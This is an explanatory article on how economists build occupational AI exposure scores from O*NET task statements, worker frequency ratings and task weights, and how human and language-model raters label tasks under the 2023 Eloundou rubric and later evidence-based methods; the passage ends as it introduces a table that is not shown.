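# Measuring occupations' exposure to AI from O*NET tasks and how often workers do them

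## Jobs as bundles of tasks, and what exposure means

An occupational AI exposure score estimates how much of an occupation's work artificial intelligence could speed up or already helps with. Researchers compute these scores for hundreds of occupations at once. According to *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026), the OECD, the International Labour Organization, the International Monetary Fund and the World Economic Forum all use frameworks of this kind to describe which workers AI may affect. The most widely used benchmark comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which estimated that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of US workers and at least half of the tasks of about 19%. Those figures are based on the models of early 2023 and on software that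 developers might build around them.

Most American exposure scores start from O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a US Department of Labor database that describes each occupation's tasks in short statements. One statement for gambling cage workers, for instance, covers cashing checks and processing credit card advances. Researchers score each task by how much AI could help with it, then average the scores into one figure for the occupation. Much of the disagreement between published figures comes from differences in how researchers score the tasks and average the scores.

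### Why economists look at tasks

By the end of the 1990s economists knew that industries and firms with more computers also employed more graduates, but they had no good explanation. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, found one by treating work as a series of tasks, such as moving an object, performing a calculation or resolving a discrepancy, and asking which of these a computer could perform. They used "routine" for tasks that follow explicit rules, such as watching the temperature of a steel finishing line or much of bookkeeping, and "nonroutine" for tasks whose rules nobody could write down, such as driving through city traffic or reading a scrawled check. AI has since moved into nonroutine mental work by learning patterns that no programmer spelled out, as del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) observe in *AI and jobs*. The distinction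 is therefore less useful than it was, but researchers still analyze jobs by their tasks.

A short formula in the 2003 paper shows why a machine that takes over some tasks need not remove the worker:

Q = (R + C)¹⁻ᵝ × Nᵝ

Q is output, R is the routine work that people do, C is computer capital, N is nonroutine work, and β is a number between 0 and 1. R and C are added together, so a computer can replace a routine worker outright. N multiplies the result, so output still needs people for the nonroutine part. When computers become cheaper, firms buy more of them and C rises. This increases the output from an extra hour of nonroutine work, which is β × ((R + C) / N)¹⁻ᵝ. Cheaper computers therefore lower the pay for routine tasks and raise the value of nonroutine ones.

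Autor and colleagues tested this with job descriptions from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, an older government catalogue of jobs, which they joined to census and survey data for 1960 to 1998. From the 1970s on, American workers did less routine work and more nonroutine work, and the change was concentrated in the industries that computerized fastest. Their model accounted for 60% of the estimated shift in demand toward college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from changes in tasks inside occupations that kept the same name, which a count of job titles would not show.

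Bank tellers are the usual example. Cash machines took over many of their tasks, yet the number of US teller jobs rose from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 by 2010, according to a case study from the University of Michigan's Ford School. Some observers say this happened because each branch needed fewer tellers, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. The case study leaves open whether automation harmed tellers, and the example shows only that an occupation can lose tasks without losing jobs.

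Computers transformed the work of both accounting clerks and inventory clerks over about four decades. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) reports that accounting clerks' wages rose by 39% while their employment fell by 32%, and that inventory clerks' wages fell by 13% while their employment grew by 175%. Autor and Thompson explain the difference by the expertise that the remaining tasks require. If a machine takes the simpler tasks, the remaining work demands more skill, fewer people qualify, and pay rises. If it takes the expert tasks, more people can do the job, and pay stagnates or falls. Their lecture slides *Expertise* (2026) imagine an occupation that loses a quarter of its tasks. Output per worker rises whichever quarter is lost, but whether wages rise and employment falls, or the reverse, depends on whether the lost tasks were the hard ones. An exposure score would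 be 25% in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

There are further reasons why the number of tasks affected is a poor guide to the number of jobs. The economist Joshua Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent* (2026), considers a lawyer who no longer has to review routine documents. The lawyer may spend the freed hours on strategy, the service may get better and cheaper, and clients may ask for more of it. Or the same amount of legal work may need fewer lawyers. The outcome depends on how strongly demand responds to price, whether the remaining tasks gain from extra attention, and whether firms redraw the job. Gans adds that two occupations with the same average exposure can differ a great deal if AI reaches a few tasks deeply in one and all the tasks slightly in the other. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, make the same distinction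 in their model of how AI changes firms' demand for labor. In the model, demand falls with the average exposure of an occupation's tasks and also depends on how far the exposure is concentrated in a few of them.

### What exposure measures

Exposure is the degree to which AI could speed up, or is used for, a task or an occupation. Most later work borrows its definition from Eloundou and colleagues, who count a task as exposed if access to a language model, or to software built on one, would cut the time a person needs for it by at least half with no loss of quality. Researchers apply this test to each task separately. In an example from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, AI can grade homework but cannot manage a classroom, so teachers count as less exposed than people who can do their entire job remotely. Other researchers use "exposure" to mean observed use, which they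 measure from chat logs or surveys that show which tasks people already bring to AI.

Neither number measures automation in the ordinary sense of a machine doing the work alone. If a task takes half as long, the worker may have time for something else, or the employer may have less need for the worker. Eloundou and colleagues deliberately left this open. They called exposure a proxy for potential economic impact and did not separate tools that help workers from tools that displace them.

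Exposure, in the sense of what AI could do, also differs from adoption. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of Americans in four waves between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed each worker up to ten of the most important activities listed for their occupation and asked which ones they did, and which they regularly did with generative AI. They compared the answers with several published exposure scores. Depending on the score, exposure accounted for between 5% and 53% of the variation in adoption across occupations. Clerical and administrative work had high predicted exposure but comparatively little use. Bick and colleagues suggest that these workers may have modest technical skills and may face compliance or data privacy rules. Occupations with low exposure but high use tended to give workers a lot of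 autonomy. Because even the best score left almost half of the variation unexplained, an exposure figure should not be read as a description of how workplaces use AI.

Inferring job loss from exposure is an even bigger step, yet Autor and Thompson note in their slides that economists "habitually equate" the two. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (Yu 2026) compares two exposure measures, one of them from Eloundou and colleagues. Both describe technical potential, not deployment or job loss. In their review of the field, Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues argue that the scores have no commonly accepted interpretation. A high score might mean that an occupation will vanish, that it will change, or that its workers will need retraining. The scores don't include wages, prices or investment costs, which could settle the matter. This is a serious objection to using exposure as a forecast, but a weaker one to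 the more modest use Gans has in mind, which is helping analysts decide where to look.

### One sum and its three inputs

Almost every occupational score comes from the same calculation. For an occupation with n tasks,

E = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ, where w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = 1.

E is the occupation's exposure. Each s is the exposure score of one task, usually between 0 (AI is no help) and 1 (AI is a great help). Each w is a task's weight, its share of the occupation's total weight. The weights sum to 1, so E is the weighted average of the scores and is on the same scale.

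The calculation needs a list of tasks, with a score and a weight for each, and any of the three can be wrong even if the others are right.

Eloundou and colleagues doubted whether an occupation can be broken down completely into tasks, since a list may leave out tacit skills that competent work requires, and some tasks cannot start until others are finished. They wrote that if the breakdown is not valid, their analysis would largely fail. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues add that the list describes work as people organize it now. An important technology often changes that organization, so a task may disappear because the new process does not need it, regardless of its exposure score.

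Exposure scores involve judgments that data cannot always settle, such as whether a task that AI could speed up only with further software or integration should count fully, by half or not at all. Mouchel and colleagues found that such tasks accounted for most of the gap between their labels and those of Eloundou and colleagues. How they counted these tasks determined whether their index showed more or fewer exposed workers than the older index. They also suggest that the 48% exposure Eloundou and colleagues assign to general pediatricians may be too high.

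The weights given to tasks determine what an exposure score measures. Suppose a teacher has four tasks: grading, preparing materials, teaching the class and meeting parents. AI scores 1 on the first two and 0 on the others. With equal weights, the teacher's exposure is 50%, which is the share of *tasks* exposed. If grading takes 20% of the teacher's hours, preparation 15%, teaching 55% and meetings 10%, then weighting by hours lowers exposure to 35%, which is the share of *working time* exposed. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, and confusion arises when someone reads the first as the second.

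The gap can be much larger in real occupations. *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the tasks AI could help massage therapists with, such as treatment plans, records and referrals, fill only 16% of their working time. Those tasks make up 44% of the occupation's tasks, counting tasks that O*NET classes as supplemental at half weight. For actuaries, the share rises from 37% of tasks to 89% of time, because the analysis and calculation that AI can speed up take most of the day. The time figures are estimates made partly with a language model, so their exact sizes deserve some caution, but the direction of the gap is what most people would expect for both jobs.

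The third question is what share of *pay* is exposed. Within an occupation where every hour earns the same wage, this equals the share of time exposed, but the two can differ when researchers combine occupations. Suppose two occupations have the same number of workers and the same hours. One pays $20 an hour and has 25% of its time exposed, and the other pays $60 and has 75% exposed. Half of all working time is then exposed, but 62.5% of all pay, because each hour in the better-paid occupation counts for three times as much. Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) estimate in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work* that tasks exposed to software built on language models account for roughly 40% of US employment but just over half of the wage bill, the total that employers pay. The employment share is more useful for judging how many people's work might change, and the wage-bill share for judging how much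 labor cost is at stake.

Wrong weights distort E only when the tasks that get too much weight have systematically higher or lower scores than the tasks that get too little. Both the right weights and the wrong ones sum to 1, so any excess on some tasks must match a shortfall on others, and if all the tasks have the same score, the errors cancel. In the teacher's case, equal weights give the two exposed tasks 15 points too much between them, and exposure comes out exactly 15 points too high. A crude set of weights may therefore work well for one occupation and badly for another, and its average accuracy across all tasks is little help in telling which occupations it suits.

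To study how AI might free up or displace labor, researchers usually need to know the share of working time spent on each task. O*NET can't supply this directly, because it surveys workers on how often they do a task but not on how long it takes. Many researchers therefore use frequency in place of time, which amounts to assuming that a phone call takes as long as a week's data analysis.

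## How O*NET lists tasks and surveys workers about them

How well frequency can stand in for working time depends partly on the survey used to measure frequency, and most exposure research relies on the same survey. *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026), written for the center that maintains O*NET, reviewed 19 studies of AI's effect on work, 16 of which used O*NET data. Two exposure indexes may therefore agree because they are based on the same task list, with the same gaps.

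### The task list

Each O*NET task statement is a single sentence, such as "Meet regularly with parents to discuss children's activities and development." Version 31.0 of the database, released in August 2026, has 18,838 task statements, according to the documentation for O*NET's *Task Statements* file. Mouchel and colleagues counted 18,796 statements for 923 occupations in version 30.2, from February 2026, or about 20 per occupation.

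Each task statement belongs to exactly one occupation. If preschool teachers and elementary school teachers both meet parents, O*NET lists two statements, perhaps in different words, and neither is marked as the same activity as the other. O*NET's analysts separately link tasks to broader categories, called detailed and intermediate work activities, which many occupations share. There are 332 intermediate activities, and some researchers study AI use at that level instead of using nearly 19,000 tasks. Every occupation also has a code, such as 53-3053.00 for shuttle drivers and chauffeurs. The first six digits come from the government's standard classification of occupations, so researchers can join the tasks to official figures on wages and employment.

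Analysts draft new task statements from sources such as comments from surveyed workers, research into new technologies and information from professional associations. The drafts go into a separate file, which O*NET's *Emerging Tasks* documentation describes as proposals for future data collection. The file for version 31.0 has 338 entries, less than 2% as many as the main list, and each is either a new task or a revision of an existing one. O*NET has also tried using ChatGPT to identify emerging tasks, starting with work that involves drones. Researchers who download only the main list miss these drafts, and those who add them have no survey ratings to weight them with.

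### The questionnaire

O*NET finds most of its respondents by sampling workplaces, then sampling employees there who do the job in question. When workers are hard to reach this way, it asks occupational experts who know the work well instead, as O*NET (2015) explained when it sought government clearance for the survey.

A respondent goes through the occupation's tasks one at a time. The first question is whether the task is relevant at all. Anyone who answers no skips to the next task. Anyone who answers yes rates how important the task is, from 1 to 5, and picks one of seven answers for how often it comes up:

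1. once per year or less
2. more than once per year
3. more than once per month
4. more than once per week
5. daily
6. several times per day
7. hourly or more often

Because of the skip, only people who do a task rate its importance and frequency. If 30% of an occupation's workers do a task, and all of them do it every day, its published frequency will be 100% "daily", although most workers in the occupation never do it. To describe the average worker, a researcher has to account for relevance when converting the answers into yearly counts. Likewise, an importance rating of 4.8 means that the people who do the task find it very important, however few they are.

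Workers say whether a task is part of their own job, while experts say whether it is relevant to the occupation and rate it as if they were doing work typical of that occupation. This difference can change the ratings. If a quarter of technicians carry out a specialized procedure, about a quarter of surveyed technicians would say it is part of their job, so its relevance would be about 25%. A panel of experts might all call it relevant because it plainly belongs to the occupation, and its relevance would then be 100%. The experts' frequency question, "How often is Task 1 performed in the occupation?", is also ambiguous. It could mean how often anyone in the occupation does the task, and in a large occupation someone does almost every task hourly. The instruction to imagine typical work should steer experts away from that reading, but they must still decide what is typical.

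Task statements can be awkward to rate. One task for people who work with young children is to help them develop health and personal habits, "such as eating, resting, and toilet behavior." The respondent has to give one frequency for all three, though meals and naps come at fixed times and trips to the toilet don't. In the statement about meeting parents, the word "regularly" already implies a frequency. A teacher who meets parents only when there is a problem might reasonably answer that the task isn't relevant, or that it is relevant and happens a few times a year. If the teacher answers that it isn't relevant, the task's relevance rating falls and the teacher's frequency isn't recorded.

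### The published ratings

O*NET publishes nine rows for each rated task. Seven give the percentage of respondents who chose each frequency category, one gives the average importance, and one gives relevance. Each row also has the number of respondents, a date, and whether workers or experts answered. O*NET also publishes the standard error (how much the figure might have differed with another sample), a 95% confidence interval, and a flag for imprecise figures that it recommends suppressing.

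The documentation for O*NET's *Task Ratings* file uses one task of shuttle drivers and chauffeurs, dated August 2025, as its example. All 66 workers who answered the first question called the task relevant, but only 62 rated its importance, which averaged 4.84, and 61 said how often they did it. Since nobody skipped the task as irrelevant, the other four or five must have left those questions blank.

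| How often | Share of workers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly or less | 0.00% | none given |
| More than yearly | 0.24% | 0.05% to 1.01% |
| More than monthly | 4.25% | 1.07% to 15.39% |
| More than weekly | 4.89% | 1.00% to 20.77% |
| Daily | 83.26% | 49.85% to 96.14% |
| Several times daily | 0.34% | 0.07% to 1.55% |
| Hourly or more | 7.02% | 0.84% to 40.27% |

One person out of 61 is 1.6%, yet two of these categories have less than half a percent, so O*NET must be giving some respondents much more weight than others. Surveys commonly do this to make a sample resemble the workforce, but it makes the result less precise. If O*NET had drawn 61 drivers at random and counted them equally, the standard error on the "daily" figure would be about 4.8 percentage points. The published standard error is 11.2 points, about what a simple random sample of only 11 drivers would give.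 Sampling several workers from the same employer probably adds to the error, since their answers are likely to be similar.

The most uncertain figure is the share of workers in the top frequency category, which could be under 1% or as high as 40%. This share also has the largest effect on any estimate of how often the average worker does the task, because a task done hourly happens many times more often than one done daily. None of the nine rows has the suppression flag, so a researcher who drops only flagged rows will keep the row for this category. The importance rating is much more precise, with a confidence interval of 4.70 to 4.98. Some of the errors in frequency will cancel out when a score averages 20 tasks, but they will cancel less in an occupation where one or two very frequent tasks get most of the weight.

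O*NET uses relevance and importance, but not frequency, to sort the list into two classes. A task is *core* if its relevance is at least 67% and its average importance is at least 3.0. All other rated tasks are *supplemental*, which covers two different situations:

- Most workers do the task but do not consider it important, with relevance of 67% or more and importance below 3.0.
- Relevance is below 67%, whatever the importance.

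A task that 60% of workers do is thus supplemental even if they all rate it 5. In an occupation with several specialties, essential tasks can be classed as supplemental because no specialty includes two-thirds of the workers.

Sampling error can also put tasks near the cutoff in the wrong category. If 44 of 66 equally weighted respondents said yes, a task's relevance would be 66.7%, just short of core, and if 45 did, it would be 68.2%. Even with a simple random sample, the margin of error at that point is about 11 percentage points either way, so a task whose true relevance is 60% or 75% could easily be misclassified. This affects exposure scores because some researchers give supplemental tasks half weight or leave them out.

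### Tasks without ratings

Some tasks have no ratings. The *Task Ratings* table in O*NET 31.0 has 165,780 rows, nine for each rated task, so it covers 18,420 tasks and omits 418, or 2.2% of the list. The gap was larger in version 30.2, for which *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026), a study of how people configure AI agents on the software platform GitHub, found a valid importance rating for 17,951 of 18,797 tasks and dropped the other 846.

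O*NET has not yet collected survey data for every occupation. Of the 923 occupations for which it collects data, 894 had task ratings in version 30.0 and 911 had them in version 31.0. Researchers can't calculate a frequency-weighted score for the remaining 12, but they can still weight those occupations' tasks equally.

Dropping unrated tasks assumes that AI can help with them about as much as with the rest. This matters little for the whole list. Since 4.5% of tasks are unrated, the share of all tasks exposed could be wrong by at most 4.5 percentage points, and only if all the unrated tasks were exposed and none of the others were, or the reverse. The error could be larger for a single occupation if many of its tasks are unrated.

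Researchers often use far fewer tasks than O*NET lists. Bouquet and Sheffi used frequency data for 12,495 tasks in version 29.0, about two-thirds of the number on the current list. Gaps in the survey are too few to explain that difference. Any filter, such as keeping only core tasks or removing imprecise ratings, shortens the list further, so two studies that both use "O*NET frequencies" may average quite different sets of tasks.

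### How old the answers are

O*NET's update figures make its task ratings look more recent than they are, because any change to an occupation's entry counts as an update. Such changes include new job titles taken from employers' advertisements and ratings of vocational interests made with machine learning. O*NET (2026) lists all 923 occupations as updated in every year from 2022 to 2025. The February 2026 release updated 886 occupations but added no new task ratings.

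According to the release notes, version 26.0 had new task ratings for 100 occupations, version 28.0 (August 2023) had new data from workers and experts for 90, and version 31.0 had new task ratings for 205. O*NET's *What's New?* (2026) lists four releases between December 2025 and August 2026, and only the last contained new task ratings. If O*NET adds one batch a year, covering some 900 occupations would take nine or ten years at the earlier pace and between four and five at the latest one. At the slower pace, the average rating would be almost five years old. It is too early to know whether O*NET can keep up the faster pace. Response rates have been falling among employers and employees, and O*NET has sampled more workplaces to compensate, as far as funding permits.

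The delay matters more when work within existing occupations changes quickly. Autor and colleagues found that computers changed the work in many occupations that kept their names. The database lists ratings from 2026 alongside ratings from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which describe work without it. Each row has a date, so researchers could report how old the answers behind a score are, or check whether using only recent answers changes their results.

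Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025), in *Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus*, criticize O*NET for infrequent updates and small samples. They instead extract the same kinds of information from a large collection of online job advertisements, which are plentiful and recent. But advertisements describe what employers want from applicants, so they may leave out routine duties that everyone takes for granted, and they rarely state how often workers do a task. They are therefore more useful for finding new tasks than for replacing O*NET's question about task frequency.

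### What the list leaves out

A survey of listed tasks cannot show how much work the list leaves out. To find out, Wang, Haupt and colleagues (2026) asked workers in six occupations to describe their everyday tasks for *TaskNet*, a project at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab. An interview system collected 2,726 descriptions from 132 workers, and AI-assisted software standardized and merged them into 202 statements. Another 318 workers then rated the statements for relevance and importance.

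Of the 202 statements, 79 had no counterpart in O*NET and 58 refined an existing description, according to EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O*NET Database* (2026). That is about 13 missing tasks for each of the six occupations, compared with about 20 that O*NET lists for each. The project's list matched 75% of O*NET's 118 tasks. Some of the roughly 30 unmatched tasks may be obsolete, and others may be real tasks that nobody mentioned, since there were only about 22 interviews per occupation.

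Wang and colleagues also compared both lists with reports from workers whose accounts they had not used to build their own. Their list covered 89% of the reported tasks and O*NET's covered 79%. The difference was much smaller for the activities in employers' job postings, where their list covered 72.5% and O*NET's covered 70.2%. The first comparison probably favors the new list somewhat, because the list and the workers' reports came from the same kind of interview. Still, if about a fifth of the tasks that workers describe are missing from O*NET, the omissions are a bigger problem than the missing ratings. They are also harder to notice than missing ratings, which show up as blanks.

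AI created few of the tasks missing from O*NET. In a research post, Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train AI models, attributed five new or changed tasks to AI adoption, including designing prompts and evaluating AI systems in software engineering, and reviewing AI-written legal material. Most of the other missing tasks must be ordinary work that O*NET either omitted or described too loosely.

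When Wang and colleagues recalculated AI exposure with the fuller task lists, some estimates rose and others fell. Exposure is a weighted average, so a new task raises it if the task's score is above the current average and lowers it if the score is below. For example, an occupation with 20 equally weighted tasks, 8 of them exposed, has an exposure of 40%. Adding 13 tasks of the same weight would raise that to 64% if AI could help with all of them and lower it to 24% if AI could help with none. If about 40% of the new tasks were exposed, the figure would hardly change. Missing tasks therefore don't bias exposure in a predictable direction, and no single correction would fix the published scores.

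Six occupations are too few to show whether the other 900 have the same gaps. Nordqvist (2026), in *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists*, adds that analysts at the O*NET Center accepted the 202 statements for the study, but this does not mean the statements are now in the public database. One of the project's researchers, Phil Lewis, works for the center, so the analysts' approval is not fully independent. The 318 raters judged relevance and importance, which is enough to sort the new tasks into core and supplemental. Including those tasks in a frequency-weighted score would still require asking workers how often they do them.

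## Scoring tasks by judging what AI could do

One way to give each task an exposure score is to have a person or a language model read the task statement and judge whether AI could speed up the work. Nobody has to have tried using AI for the task, so researchers can score the whole database at once, including tasks for which no AI product exists yet. But the scores depend on who makes the judgment, which AI system they have in mind and how the question is phrased.

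### The 2023 rubric

Most judged scores descend from the rubric that Eloundou and colleagues wrote in 2023 around their test of halving a task's time at equal quality. Quality counts as equal if a third party, usually whoever receives the work, would not notice or care that a model had helped. Each task then falls into one of three classes:

- E0, no exposure: the model saves little or no time, or makes the result worse.
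- E1, direct exposure: a chatbot such as ChatGPT can halve the time with nothing added.
- E2, exposure through further software: the chatbot alone cannot halve the time, but software that developers could build on top of it would.

Raters marked tasks that need image capabilities separately, as E3, and the researchers merged these into E2.

Eloundou and colleagues concede that the 50% threshold is somewhat arbitrary. They chose it because raters could apply it easily, and because they expected real savings to fall short of the raters' estimates. Any threshold loses information. A task that AI shortens by 40% gets the same label as one it cannot help with, and a task shortened by half gets the same label as one shortened by 90%. If workers in an occupation spend half their time on E1 tasks, AI could save at least a quarter of their working time, but the labels cannot show how much more.

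To turn labels into numbers, the researchers gave E1 tasks a score of 1 and E0 tasks a score of 0. They did not settle on one score for E2 and published three measures instead. The measure α (alpha) gives E2 tasks no credit, β (beta) gives them half, and ζ (zeta) gives them full credit. Half credit is meant to allow for the extra investment that new software requires. For an occupation with 20 equally weighted tasks, of which 3 are E1, 8 are E2 and 9 are E0, the three measures are:

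α = 3/20 = 15%

β = (3 + ½ × 8)/20 = 35%

ζ = (3 + 8)/20 = 55%

These figures are close to the averages that Eloundou and colleagues found across occupations. The credit given to E2 tasks has a much larger effect on the headline numbers. By the human raters' labels, 3% of US workers have more than half of their tasks exposed if E2 tasks get no credit, and 49% do if they get full credit.

### Human raters and GPT-4

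For the human labels, the researchers rated activities that plainly require physical effort or dexterity, and contractors who had reviewed the output of earlier GPT models for OpenAI rated the rest. The raters mostly judged O*NET's 2,087 detailed work activities rather than individual tasks, so they usually did not know which occupation they were judging. For example, "Execute sales or other financial transactions" gets a single label, although casino cage workers do this in person and online merchants do it at a computer. The researchers collected more labels for individual tasks where the raters and the model disagreed most. They acknowledged that good labels would need people who do the jobs or know them in depth.

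For the second set, an early version of GPT-4 labeled all 19,265 tasks, this time with the occupation attached. The researchers had adjusted its prompt to bring its answers closer to a sample of human labels.

GPT-4 and the human raters put a task in the same class 65.6% of the time. They agreed on whether a task was E1 for 80.8% of tasks, but each put only about 15% of tasks in E1, and two raters who assigned that label at random at that rate would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between their E1 labels was just 0.22. They agreed on whether a task was exposed at all, as either E1 or E2, for 82.1% of tasks, when chance would give about 50%, and the correlation was 0.65. The raters were therefore fairly consistent about which tasks AI might eventually speed up, but not about which ones it can speed up without new software.

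GPT-4 also changed about a quarter of its labels when given a reworded version of the rubric. Many tasks were hard to label for reasons that had little to do with the model's abilities. Using the model in meetings and negotiations would require several people to change their habits, some decisions and counseling call for human judgment by law or custom, and other software already handles tasks such as making reservations. The two sets of labels agree more closely at the level of occupations, where many disagreements about individual tasks cancel out.

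Mouchel and colleagues point out that researchers were still using the 2023 labels in 2026, including in studies of employment. They say this is partly because Eloundou and colleagues designed the labeling without planning to repeat it. The chatbots that raters had in mind in 2023 ran on GPT-3.5 models, which could not do multi-step work in a browser as current systems can. Mouchel and colleagues use GPT-4's labels as the benchmark, although Eloundou and colleagues presented the human ratings as their main results.

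### How far the indices agree

Other researchers had scored occupations for AI before Eloundou and colleagues did. Michael Webb compared the text of AI patents with descriptions of job tasks, so a task scores high if inventors have patented something that does similar work. Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans linked AI's capabilities to the abilities that O*NET lists for each occupation. Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock wrote the closest forerunner of the 2023 rubric, which scores how well work activities suit machine learning.

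*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) reports a correlation of only 0.31 between Webb's index and the Felten index, so either one accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the other. Webb's index is based on patents and Felten's on abilities, and neither was designed with language models in mind. Eloundou and colleagues found that the earlier measures and wages together explained 60% to 72% of the variation in their own scores.

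Schaal also built a new index. Three language models rated about 19,000 O*NET tasks on four traits that might make work easy or hard to automate in the long run, such as how much training data is available and how much the work relies on know-how that workers cannot put into words. The resulting occupation scores correlate at 0.72 with those of Eloundou and colleagues. Schaal takes this as support for using AI models as raters, since the two prompts asked different questions.

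That is some support, but both sets of scores came from language models that read the same short task statements and may make similar mistakes. Schaal found, for example, that Gemini 2.5 Flash gave high scores to occupations with "technician" in the title, from pharmacy to forestry, apparently because of the title itself. This put pharmacy technicians among the five most exposed occupations in the combined index.

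Raters can also disagree when they use the same rubric. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 apply the rubric of Eloundou and colleagues to O*NET tasks. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) reports that the models in that study agreed on only 57% to 73% of labels, and that average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51 depending on the model, a more than threefold difference. A published average therefore depends as much on the rater as on the work.

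The broad pattern across occupations is more stable. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared exposure measures from several studies and found that they tend to show higher exposure in high-wage jobs. A researcher can probably rely on any recent index to tell whether accountants are more exposed than roofers, but cannot rely on one for the percentage of accountants' work that is exposed.

### Rating tasks with evidence

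Giving a model evidence to reason from is one way to make its ratings depend less on which model is used. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi argued for this approach in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (May 2026). They had three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, rate every task with and without evidence about current AI.

The first test measured how stable the ratings were when temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, was raised from 0 to 1. With a plain prompt, the labels of more than 20% of tasks changed. When the model had evidence and instructions on how to reason, fewer than 1.6% changed. The added stability makes the ratings easier to reproduce but not necessarily more accurate, since a model can make the same mistake every time.

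In the second test, five annotators judged which label was better for 200 tasks on which the two methods disagreed, without knowing which method had produced which label. The majority preferred the evidence-based label in 70.1% of cases and the plain one in 24.3%. However, the annotators were the researchers and members of their group, and they agreed with one another only moderately.

Mouchel and colleagues later published a larger version in *Who Counts as Exposed?* It used seven open-weight models from six developers to rate all 18,796 tasks in O*NET 30.2. Each rating went through several steps:

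1. A search system looked for passages relevant to the task among some 32,000 news articles from 2025 and 2026 and 21,000 research abstracts. It kept up to five passages.
2. The prompt added six O*NET survey ratings for the whole occupation, such as how often workers talk face to face and how much exactness matters.
3. The model split the task into two to five subtasks and labeled each one.
4. The subtask that takes up most of the worker's time, which the researchers call the bottleneck, set the label for the whole task.

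Raters also had to imagine a newer AI system, a 2026 chatbot that can plan, browse the web, fill in forms and work in ordinary office software with the worker's own login. E1 therefore covers work that would have needed extra software in 2023. E2 now refers to deeper integration, such as a secure connection to a company's internal records.

The bottleneck rule prevents a task from being rated as exposed just because AI can help with a small piece of paperwork. Lawyers present and summarize cases to judges and juries, and AI can help draft the summary, but if the presentation takes most of the time, the task is E0. This fits the original test, because AI cannot halve the time for a task if it helps with less than half of the work. The rule can also overstate exposure. If AI halves a subtask that takes 60% of the time, the whole task takes only 30% less time, yet a rater who applies the rule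 mechanically would label it E1.

To find out what the evidence contributed, Mouchel and colleagues ran the seven models again without the passages, the survey ratings or the subtask instructions. They also combined the seven scores, first as a plain average and then with unequal weights chosen so that the combined scores would best match the tasks for which people already use Claude. They call the second method calibration. The table compares the four results with GPT-4's 2023 labels, with half credit for E2 and E3 throughout.

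| Ratings | Average task score | Workers in occupations above 0.5 (millions) | Separating physical from other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 labels (GPT-4) | 0.348 | 36.2 | 0.815 |
| 2026, no evidence, plain average | 0.465 | 69.0 | 0.915 |
| 2026, no evidence, calibrated | 0.377 | 49.9 | 0.914 |
| 2026, evidence, plain average | 0.311 | 39.0 | 0.885 |
| 2026, evidence, calibrated | 0.257 | 30.1 | 0.866 |

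The last column gives the probability that a randomly chosen non-physical task scores higher than a randomly chosen physical one, so 0.5 would be no better than chance. The physical and non-physical labels come from researchers who study Microsoft's Copilot, so the labels are independent of the Claude data.

All four sets of 2026 ratings separate the two kinds of task better than the 2023 labels. Part of the improvement comes from averaging ratings from seven models, which allows many possible scores, while the 2023 labels have only three. When Mouchel and colleagues rounded the new scores to the same three values, the calibrated version with evidence did worse than the 2023 labels.

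Evidence lowered the scores without improving the ranking of tasks. The average fell by a third, from 0.465 to 0.311, and the number of workers in highly exposed occupations fell by 30 million. But the ratings without evidence were better at separating physical tasks from the rest, and about as good or better at identifying tasks that people use Claude for. At the occupation level, evidence raised the correlation with Claude use by 0.05 to 0.06. The experiment therefore supports a weaker version of the May paper's case for evidence. It doesn't show which ingredient lowered the scores, because the researchers removed all three together. The bottleneck rule alone might explain much of the drop.

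Calibration lowered the scores again, mainly because only 7.6% of the tasks showed any recorded Claude use under the measure. The best match therefore gave 51% of the total weight to the model with the lowest scores, Alibaba's Qwen3, and none to two of the other six. Mouchel and colleagues recommend the plain average for describing what AI can do, because calibrated scores also reflect how one company's customers use AI.

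The calibrated ranking of occupations remains close to the 2023 one, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but some occupations' scores changed a lot. General pediatricians dropped from 0.48 to 0.05, and court reporters from 0.96 to 0.21. Paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86, and market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89. Scores mostly fell for work done live or in person and rose for work with documents and data.

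Some of the low scores look too low. Among tasks with recorded Claude use, 23.6% are scored E0 in the calibrated version and 12.3% in the plain average. One is critical care nurses' documentation of patients' medical histories. These cases do not prove the labels wrong, because people can use AI for a task without halving its time, but a score of zero does not mean AI is no use for the task. The rating models are also much smaller than the leading systems they judged, which may make them cautious. News coverage of AI concentrates on office work, so the models had less information for judging manual jobs. Nobody outside the project has checked the labels against the judgment of people who do the work.

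### The credit for software that does not exist

In 2023, GPT-4 put 41.4% of tasks in E2 or E3. With evidence, the seven models put between 12% and 24% in those categories, which explains most of the gap between the old labels and the new ones. Mouchel and colleagues kept the conventional half credit for these tasks only for comparability, so they recalculated their results for credits from 0 to 1. The table shows the number of US workers, in millions, in occupations with exposure above 0.5.

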